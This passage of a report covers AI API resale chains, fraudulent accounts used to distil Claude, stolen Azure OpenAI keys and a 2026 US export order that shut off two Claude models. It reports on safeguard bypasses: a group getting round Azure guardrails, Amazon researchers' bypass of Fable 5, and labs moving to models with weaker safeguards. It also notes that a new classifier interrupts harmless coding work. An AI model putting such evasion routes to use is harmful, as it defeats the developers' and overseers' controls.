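| Company | Whose account it sees | Terms that bind the account holder | What it could say about identity |
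|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | The paralegal's | The firm's own terms | Probably her name, email address and network address |
| OpenRouter | The firm's | OpenRouter's terms and the developer's terms for the model | The firm's contact and payment details |
| AWS | OpenRouter's | AWS's customer agreement and service terms | That OpenRouter sent the request |
| Anthropic | OpenRouter's, through AWS | Anthropic's Bedrock terms and any resale agreement | That OpenRouter is the customer, if AWS or the resale agreement identifies it |

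An investigator at AWS would have to ask OpenRouter for the firm's name and then ask the firm about the paralegal. A hashed identifier might help OpenRouter find the right account faster, but OpenRouter doesn't disclose whether it sends one to Bedrock.

When OpenRouter resells a model through AWS, it also chooses the data settings. AWS requires the account holder to accept data retention for Fable 5. OpenRouter is the account holder, so its choice covers the prompts of customers who have no contract with AWS. Those customers have to rely on OpenRouter's privacy labels. The "Safety Retention" label means that OpenRouter or the company running the model may keep prompts and answers from any request, flagged or not, but only to prevent abuse. Customers can set their accounts to avoid routes with this label.

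Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, added another layer on 16 November 2026, when it began sending requests for chat models through OpenRouter. According to the notice Releasebot reposted, this covered 160 models from 38 developers. Customers can use a key from the company that runs the model, or let Hugging Face route the request and charge their Hugging Face account. With the second option, the company running the model may be two intermediaries away from the customer. Less is at stake than with Claude, because many of these models are open-weight.

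### The case for asking so little

Aggregators have good reasons for keeping sign-up short. A student can compare a dozen developers' models for $5 without opening an account and signing a contract with each one. OpenRouter adds no markup to model prices and makes its money from a fee on credit purchases. If one company's servers fail, OpenRouter sends the request to another company that runs the same model, which may matter a lot to a small business that depends on it. After OpenRouter rebuilt this routing in October 2026, 46% fewer requests hit a capacity error in a live experiment, though the cost per request rose 6%.

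Privacy is the other big attraction. OpenRouter stores prompts only if the customer agrees, except in cases such as batch processing and abuse prevention, and gives a 1% discount to customers who let it use their data. DuckDuckGo, a search company that also offers a chat service, goes further. A moderation company checks uploaded images for child sexual abuse material, but DuckDuckGo doesn't tell it who sent them. DuckDuckGo also says nobody can connect its usage statistics to an individual. Someone who asks a model about an illness or an abusive partner has good reason to want this privacy, and an identity check might deter them from asking.

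Easy sign-up and fallback also worry developers. A customer who can open an account with an email address and $5 can replace a blocked account just as cheaply, although OpenRouter forbids opening several accounts to get around its limits. Fallback can spread one customer's questions across Anthropic, AWS and Google, so that none of them sees the whole pattern. OpenRouter reduces this on Hugging Face by keeping a conversation with the company that has already stored part of it to speed up processing. But Houze's two questions came from separate conversations, so this might not have kept them together. OpenRouter also hasn't published whether a safety refusal counts as an error that sends the request to the next company.

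Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require its direct customers' users to follow its usage and regional policies too, so an aggregator that buys from Anthropic has to consider who its own customers are. It could do more to catch misuse without asking every customer for ID. OpenRouter said that from 27 October 2026 it would screen every request in transit for child sexual abuse material, including requests with zero data retention, and keep suspect content for human review where the law required it. Preparations for a cyberattack are much harder to recognise than known abuse images, especially when each request is screened separately.

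## What do fraudulent accounts and unauthorised resale show about the chain?

Anthropic knows OpenRouter, though it may not know OpenRouter's customers. Other resellers hide their role by opening accounts under false names or using other people's accounts, so the developer sees what look like ordinary customers. People in the trade call these services relays or transfer stations.

Some relays operate quite openly in China. One occupant of a Beijing office building told reporters that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers who advertise on public websites, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

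The documented failures have three main causes. A seller may accept a false identity, an outsider may misuse a genuine customer's account, or a genuine customer may pass its access to people the developer has barred.

### False identities

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

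The laboratories got this access from commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller replaced it.

The resellers spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds. Anthropic didn't name those companies or say how many accounts were on each cloud, so its report can't show whether they checked customers better or worse than Anthropic did. Anthropic said that fraudsters most often got in through accounts for education, security research programmes and start-ups, and that it had tightened verification for all three.

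Each account produced about 670 exchanges on average, which one busy developer could easily generate. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. The accounts in DeepSeek's campaign, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. To work out who was responsible, Anthropic used network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

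Anthropic's totals may leave out some of the traffic on Bedrock, where it couldn't read prompts in February 2026.

None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The attribution is therefore Anthropic's own, and its post gives conclusions rather than account records. Anthropic also used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. But the detail about payment methods and staff profiles suggests the accusation is more than a guess from traffic volumes.

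### Larger campaigns after February

Closing those accounts didn't end the problem. In the summer, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave a much larger count for Alibaba over a longer, overlapping period, and named seven Chinese laboratories in all. It published figures for five of them:

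| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one reseller's network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
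| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so closing one reseller's network can affect several laboratories. This is one reason Anthropic tries to trace accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one at a time.

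According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as its Kimi model's. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If it spread them evenly over the 5,380 accounts, each account sent fewer than six a day. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

One of the people behind those requests was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and, in Anthropic's assessment, was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. That user thought they were using Kimi and had never tried to use Claude, so Anthropic had no opportunity to ask them for a passport.

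### Free credit on Amazon Bedrock

Resellers have also exploited a cloud platform's own sign-up process. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, September 2026) describes criminals who hijack AI accounts or use up free trial credits and resell the access. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login and identity software. One site that Okta's team found exploited the free credit AWS gives to new Bedrock accounts, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. The operators pooled these accounts and sent each buyer's request through one of them. They offered several Claude models, including Opus 4.8.

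These accounts had passed AWS's ordinary checks. It's unclear whether the operators invented the account holders or used real people's details. Either way, AWS was giving customers it knew little about credit that was worth reselling. A scheme like this would be more expensive if AWS, before granting credit, applied a rule similar to OpenAI's, which lets each person verify only one organisation or account.

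### Genuine customers with stolen keys

TechTarget reported that Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that outsiders were using stolen API keys for Azure OpenAI, its service for OpenAI's models. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group found credentials that customers had accidentally made public and used them to get into those customers' accounts.

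Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports that the group bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, along with instructions for making harmful material such as non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. The group did not need to open an account with Microsoft to resell access.

Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the case became public the following month. On 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two members in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. By then, suspected members had emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft had identified only part of the group, and its claims were still allegations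 in a civil suit.

The customers whose keys the group stole may have passed one of the stricter checks on the market, since in 2023 Microsoft had required businesses to register how they planned to use OpenAI's models. Asking those customers more questions would have made no difference, because their answers would have been true. Microsoft or the customers needed to notice that an account had started behaving differently. Keys that expired quickly would also have helped.

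Anthropic says relays that sell access to Claude often use credentials stolen from legitimate companies and individuals, as well as accounts opened with false identities. Stricter checks at sign-up could therefore push some relays towards theft.

### Genuine companies that pass access on

Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, gave its employees corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity, according to people cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. If so, the customer was a real, registered company. Ant was giving access to people Anthropic had barred, though it wasn't reselling Claude in the usual sense.

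The administrator in Singapore would probably have passed a passport check. An ownership check on the Singapore entity would have revealed the problem, assuming Ant held more than half of it. The cloud platforms' published sign-up steps don't include an ownership check.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax hid its ownership more carefully, running a relay through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The relay sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set it up to collect conversations for training. Anthropic doesn't say how the shell company got access to Claude. If it opened accounts in its own name, identity documents would have shown a real person running a real company. A company register might not have revealed MiniMax either, because a shell company can list a nominee as its owner.

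SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, got some of its training data by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which apps and routing services had saved and sold. It didn't need a Claude account to do this, so no check on SenseTime as a customer could have prevented the purchase. Developers would instead have to control what intermediaries store, which is difficult if they don't know the intermediary exists.

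### Measured studies of resale

Developers learn about this market from the accounts they catch, while researchers have studied it by buying access themselves. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines services it calls shadow APIs, which offer access to proprietary models in restricted regions, use their own credentials and don't disclose where they send requests. The definition excludes OpenRouter and Azure because they document their routes.

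The researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that called language models through an API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. By searching for the same web addresses elsewhere, they eventually found 17 services, used in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where developers restrict access. Many buyers of unauthorised access are therefore academics who want to run an experiment.

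The sellers are much harder to identify. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid corporate registration. Four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. A developer that traced misuse to one of these services might not find anyone who could identify the service's customers.

The team then tested three popular services between September and December 2025, with eight models on each. They sent questions whose answers tend to differ between models, and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, two services that claimed to sell GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of a small Chinese open-weight model. In a controlled trial, the method wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time, so error is unlikely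 to explain most of the 11 mismatches.

A model that passed the identity test could still perform badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services, but on a set of medical exam questions it scored 37% through them and about 84% through Google. The researchers suspect that the services had reduced how much the model could reason before answering.

In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays. Seven of the ten cheap relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official models', compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, that gap could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and quality.

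Wu and colleagues also found that, for identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. The researchers confirmed that one of these relays charged for the extra tokens. The relays may have added hidden instructions to the prompt or inflated the count.

Neither study shows how common fraud is across the market. Zhang and colleagues found their services through academic code. Wu and colleagues left out relays that took only cryptocurrency or had no English website, and their sample may include authorised resellers. Neither team could see where the relays got their access, so the results don't show which customer check failed.

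*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) ranked 49 relays and found a median discount of 97.8% at the cheapest one. A company that paid the official price couldn't sell at that discount for long. This suggests that such a relay gets its access through fraud or free credit, exploits a subscription, or sends customers to a cheaper model.

The size of the market is uncertain. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) gives 80,000 in its headline but "over 10,800" in its summary. Some relays substitute other models, so neither number would measure how much access to Claude or GPT people actually buy.

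### What would have stopped each case?

This table sorts the main cases by cause. The last three columns are judgements based on the published accounts.

| Case | Cause | Stricter identity check | Monitoring | Sharing between companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay networks used by Chinese laboratories | Mostly false identities, plus stolen keys | Would have blocked many accounts | Found the campaigns | Needed when a network spans several clouds |
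| Bedrock accounts opened for free credit | False or duplicate account holders | Would help if it limited accounts per person | Could detect a shared pool | Less important if the pool is all on AWS |
| Storm-2139 | Genuine customers' stolen keys | No | Essential | Could warn customers and other platforms |
| Ant Group | A genuine company passing on access | Only if it covered ownership | Difficult if traffic appears to come from Singapore | Could connect direct and cloud accounts |
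| MiniMax's shell company | Hidden owner; source of access unknown | Only if it uncovered the real owner | Could reveal resale | Could help identify the owner |
| SenseTime's purchased transcripts | Intermediaries sold saved conversations | No | Unlikely to reveal a sale | Could identify intermediaries that sell data |

A strict identity check would be most effective against mass account creation. For a reseller that needs 20,000 accounts, producing a physical ID and a live selfie for each one would be expensive. The reseller might still pay real people to open accounts, and Lenhard describes merchants at the top of the market who specialise in supplying such accounts. These would pass the check, but their usage would not look like one person's.

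Anthropic can ask for ID when it sees signs of resale, and bans accounts that don't provide it. Checking only those accounts spares most customers the inconvenience, but it can miss a relay whose accounts each look ordinary. Osawa reported in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code just after the ID policy began but didn't know whether the policy was the reason.

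As with the extortion group's three accounts, AWS and Anthropic would have to share information to connect a relay's Bedrock accounts with the ones it holds directly with Anthropic. In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. It didn't say what the cloud providers sent back, or whether they closed accounts as a result.

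These efforts hadn't closed the market by October, when IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported that it had expanded rapidly. In November, Feldman argued that the US government already had the tools to pursue the resellers.

The restricted tiers have held up better so far. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted customers could use. That may be because there were few accounts to steal or imitate, so the lack of attempts is only weak evidence that vetting would work for millions of ordinary customers. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, which is on general sale. When Fable's safeguards hindered the attempt, Zhipu gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

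## Why did an order about nationality shut the models off for everyone?

Cloud platforms' published sign-up steps for Claude ask about a customer's company, address or industry, but not about the nationality of the people who will use the model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off worldwide. One of them, Fable 5, stayed off for 18 days.

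### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. AWS, Microsoft and Google offered Fable 5 on their clouds the same day. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

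On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

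Anthropic left the models up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's account, carried by News Times (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before exporting either model, re-exporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it to a new user within a foreign country. The letter also covered "deemed exports", the term in US export rules for giving controlled technology to a foreigner who is already in the United States. The restrictions therefore applied to a Canadian in Chicago as well as one in Toronto, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company failed to comply.

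The law firm Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented because the government had extended export controls to a model and access to it (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Earlier US controls had focused on chips and chipmaking tools.

### Why nobody could pick out the foreign users

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

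A US billing or network address doesn't show that the person using it is American. An order covering only people outside the United States would have been easier to enforce, because Anthropic and the platforms could have blocked foreign addresses and accepted that some users would get through with a VPN.

Anthropic had been asking some users for identity documents since April, but these wouldn't have helped it much in working out which users the order covered. Most users had never had to show one. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which non-citizens can also hold. Even a foreign passport might not have settled the matter, because US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens.

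The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka argued that the shutdown could have been far smaller if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities. That is probably right for people with their own Claude accounts, but much less convincing for customers who came through a cloud platform, because the account holder there is usually an organisation with many users.

When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock, AWS gave accounts access gradually, based partly on how much they already used Bedrock. Suppose one of those accounts belongs to the firm with the contract-summarising app, a US company with a US address and bank card. One of its engineers, who tests prompts on Fable 5, is an Indian citizen on a work visa. The paralegal who uploads leases through the app is Brazilian and works in Boston. Both are using the model in breach of the order, but AWS sees correctly signed requests from an American company.

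The firm could probably tell whether the engineer is a US citizen, since US employers record this when they check a new hire's right to work. It has no such record for the paralegal, who works for somebody else. If the app also summarises a batch of leases overnight, no one is using it when the request goes out, and the firm may not know who will read the summaries.

Blocking foreign companies would have missed both of these people. It would also have cut off Americans who work for foreign companies, whom the order didn't cover.

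The other routes have the same problem. Anthropic would have learned nothing about the engineer or the paralegal from the sign-up form for Claude Platform on AWS, and OpenRouter might have sent Anthropic only a hashed identifier.

Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because that was the only safe way to comply with the order. On the evening of 12 June, no company in the chain had a way to collect proof of citizenship, and Anthropic faced criminal penalties for serving the wrong person. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, predicted people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models.

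### How the clouds carried out the suspension

At 8:50 p.m. Washington time, about three and a half hours after it received the letter, Anthropic posted a notice that it had suspended the models on its own services, according to a copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Thirty-six minutes later, AWS told Bedrock customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" and that other models were unaffected, according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026).

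The government had addressed its letter to Anthropic, and AWS presented the withdrawal as Anthropic's request. The speed suggests that a developer can have a whole model removed from another company's cloud within hours, at least when both companies want to comply. AWS didn't need to know anything about its customers to do this.

GitHub also suspended Fable 5 that day across every product in Copilot, Microsoft's coding service, after Anthropic's announcement (GitHub, 2026). Fable 5 disappeared from Foundry too. When Microsoft announced on 29 June that Claude in Foundry was generally available, the offer included neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026).

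The evidence for Google is less direct. Around the end of June, Google Cloud told developers on its forum that Fable 5 would be "returning soon", and Anthropic listed Google Cloud among the places where it still had to restore access.

The suspension also broke products built on the model. *Duo* (2026), an incident record from GitLab, which makes software-development tools, reports that everyone who selected Fable in the company's chat assistant got an error until GitLab's engineers removed the model from the service. American users lost Fable along with everyone else, though users could switch to another model by hand.

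### Amazon as seller, investor and informant

Amazon sold access to Fable 5 through AWS, was a major investor in Anthropic, and employed the researchers who wrote the report that prompted the government's order. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

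An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that, for a large cloud provider, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that Amazon doesn't share details of such discussions. The spokesperson described governments asking Amazon for advice, while Axios' sources said that Amazon placed the call. Both could be true if officials asked for more after the first conversation.

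Amazon had little obvious commercial reason to want the model withdrawn. AWS lost a product it had launched three days earlier, and the order could have hurt the value of Amazon's stake. Amazon sells competing models of its own, but none of these accounts offers evidence that this competition influenced the report. It's unclear whether Amazon took its findings to Anthropic before it went to the government.

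Anthropic disputed how much the findings mattered. It says the weaker models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every model it tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from them.

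Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the model had done what defenders need it to do. But Anthropic had invited her to read the report, and most of the other published evidence about it also comes from Anthropic.

In the administration's view, Anthropic wouldn't take a warning seriously. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An official argued that other companies' models didn't meet the bar for a national security threat that Mythos had set. Anthropic had helped set that bar by arguing, when it introduced Mythos, that the model was too dangerous for broad release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes an X post by cybersecurity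 researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had itself supplied the legal case for the order.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the best case for acting so fast. If officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, it was cautious to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. That is a reasonable defence of the speed, but it doesn't explain why the order had to be based on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The department probably used export-control law because it was available, and that law is built around foreigners.

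In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that it did not need their review (S&P Global, 2026).

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, for a few organisations. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for those named in an annex. He wrote that the department had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with someone else, and found the safeguards appropriate. Anthropic described these organisations as US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

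This exemption was much easier to apply than the original order. It covered deemed exports, so the named organisations apparently didn't have to separate their foreign staff from their American staff. Anthropic only had to find each organisation's account and turn the model on.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, a date also given in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Some small websites wrongly reported that it had come back on 18 June with nationality checks. The withdrawal letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covered deemed exports, so Anthropic no longer had to know anyone's nationality.

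According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to three conditions:

- It would look for security risks and address them without waiting for the government to ask.
- It would help develop standards for future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

In its own post, Anthropic also promised to give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so the officials could test the models and safeguards before release. It said it would tell the government about serious bypasses of its safeguards and share its threat reports with the government before publishing them.

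Anthropic's technical fix was a new classifier, which also had nothing to do with nationality. The company says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. The government had restricted who could use the model because of something the model could do, and it lifted the restriction after Anthropic changed the safeguards.

Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity to the government. AWS itself now reviews Fable traffic on Bedrock, so Anthropic can report misuse there only after AWS tells Anthropic about it.

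Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of safeguard bypasses. The draft scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. With a shared scale, a platform and a developer could at least debate a bypass's severity using the same criteria before one of them contacts the White House.

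### Did the clouds really come back later?

On 30 June, Anthropic promised to restore Fable 5 on its own services the next day, and on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry "as quickly as possible". It didn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that Anthropic could install the new classifier and reopen access on its own servers, but had to coordinate with AWS and Google where those companies ran the model. On Foundry, Anthropic ran the model itself but still needed Microsoft to make it available to customers again.

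Any delay on Bedrock was tiny. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, records a successful request at 3:50 p.m. Japan time on 1 July. That was 11:50 p.m. on 30 June in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based. Bedrock may therefore have restored access at the same time as Anthropic's own services, or earlier.

The return was patchy, though. Classmethod got an answer through Bedrock's older endpoint with requests kept within US data centres. Worldwide routing produced errors, and the newer endpoint returned a message that the model didn't exist. Later on 1 July, GitHub announced in a post reproduced by traeai (2026) that Fable 5 was back in Copilot.

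### What a nationality order would require

The June order ended before any company had to build a way to block only the people it covered. The table shows what each company would have needed. The last column is a judgement based on the sign-up steps and the route a request takes.

| Company | What it knew about the people using the model in June 2026 | What it would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for its direct users | Contact and payment details, plus ID for some | Get proof of citizenship or permanent residence from each person, and watch for shared accounts |
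| AWS, Google or Microsoft | The customer's account and billing country, and which credentials made the request | Block every account until the customer confirms that only permitted people can use it |
| An aggregator | The customer's contact and payment details | Get the same confirmation from its own customers, and pass it to the company running the model |
| A company whose staff use the model | Its employees, and usually their citizenship status | Give permitted staff their own credentials, and keep the model out of shared tools |
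| A company that sells an app built on the model | Perhaps a user's name and email address | Check the citizenship of its users, or move them all to another model |

Employers have the easiest job, but it is still hard because a company may not know that a tool it bought last year now uses Claude Fable 5. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look beyond the people who log in to Claude directly. A foreign employee might reach the model through a sales tool, a coding assistant, or an automated agent that chooses its own model. The firm also told companies to check for software that automatically adopts the newest model, and for suppliers that might keep sending requests to a suspended one.

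The app seller is in the worst position. If a product that summarises leases asked every user for a passport, the lost customers would probably cost the seller more than a better model is worth. Most sellers would switch all their users, American and foreign, to a model the order didn't cover.

Anthropic and the cloud platforms would then depend on statements they couldn't check. The contract-summarising firm could label each request "permitted user", and AWS couldn't tell whether the firm had looked at a passport or just set its code to add the label to every request. The licence would determine whether Anthropic could safely rely on such a label. If the government still held Anthropic liable for every foreigner who gained access, the company would have good reason to turn the model off for everyone again.

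## What does the law require of developers, platforms and resellers?

The June order was a letter to one company, and it lasted less than three weeks. The general rules in the United States and the European Union require much less of companies that sell access to a model. As of early December 2026, none of the main ones required a seller to establish who a customer was before letting it call a finished model through an API. Sanctions law comes closest, because it penalizes companies that serve prohibited customers, but it does not specify how companies must avoid serving them.

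Most of the relevant US rules concern renting computing power. A customer who rents servers can install its own software and train its own model on them, while a customer who calls Claude sends a prompt to software that somebody else has installed. The law may treat these two uses very differently, even though the same AWS account can do both.

### The cloud identification rule that never arrived

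In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, explain that the order followed the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks. The effort stalled early in the Biden administration because industry objected. When it resumed, it also aimed to find out which foreigners were using American servers to train powerful AI models. Commerce published its proposed rules on 29 January 2024.

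The proposal covered US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", such as rented servers and storage. Each company would have needed a written customer identification programme suited to its size, products and risks. According to a February 2024 summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the programme would have had to give the company a reasonable belief that it knew each foreign customer's true identity, and a sound basis for verifying the beneficial owners. Companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and network addresses, and certified their programmes to Commerce every year. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) pointed out that these duties would have added to existing obligations under export-control and sanctions law. The maximum penalty would have been 20 years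 in prison.

The proposal would also have required a US provider to make sure that every foreign reseller of its services had a written programme too, and to notify Commerce of that programme. If a reseller failed to keep one, the provider would have had to close the reseller's account. A reseller could have adopted the provider's programme instead of writing its own, but it would presumably still have carried out the checks itself, since the provider might never deal with the reseller's customers.

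Providers would also have had to report when they learned that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have covered the computing power involved, the start and end dates, and the customer's security practices. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, but not necessarily what the customer is training on them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, therefore asked Commerce in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) to let providers rely on customers' certifications about their models. That would have made the reports easier to produce but less useful, because a customer planning cyberattacks could falsely certify that its model was harmless.

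Allison and Triolo reported that French AI experts feared the rule would threaten privacy and trade secrets, and thought it could strengthen American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. Wilson Sonsini warned that the definition of a reportable model was so broad that Commerce might receive reports on nearly every foreign party that trained one.

Commerce had aimed to issue final rules by the end of 2024, and Allison and Triolo thought the complaints were unlikely to stop the rules. But *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed. AGORA collected that text in March 2025, and there is no sign of a final rule since, so the identification requirement is not currently binding. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reports on AI training, but the identification requirement rested on Trump's own 2021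 order, so Commerce could presumably still revive it.

Even a final rule might not have covered Claude on Bedrock. The draft definition covered only services on which a customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". A Bedrock customer can't install anything on the server that runs Claude, so Bedrock resembles an online spreadsheet more than a rented computer. However, Wilson Sonsini noted that Commerce also wanted to include services that perform predefined tasks, such as domain-name lookup, so the limits of the definition were unclear.

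The rule could still have helped indirectly. AWS would have had to verify foreign customers who rented its servers, and many of them probably use the same accounts to call models. If the start-up in Dublin had rented a server, AWS would have had to check who owned the Singapore holding company, and would probably have found the owner in Shenzhen. The extortion group could have avoided the check by registering its three firms in the United States, because the proposal covered only foreign customers.

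### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

A different Commerce rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued it to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls on advanced chips by renting them in other countries. Rather unusually, BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

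The central requirement applies to companies that export or re-export advanced chips, or transfer them within a foreign country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), such a company needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

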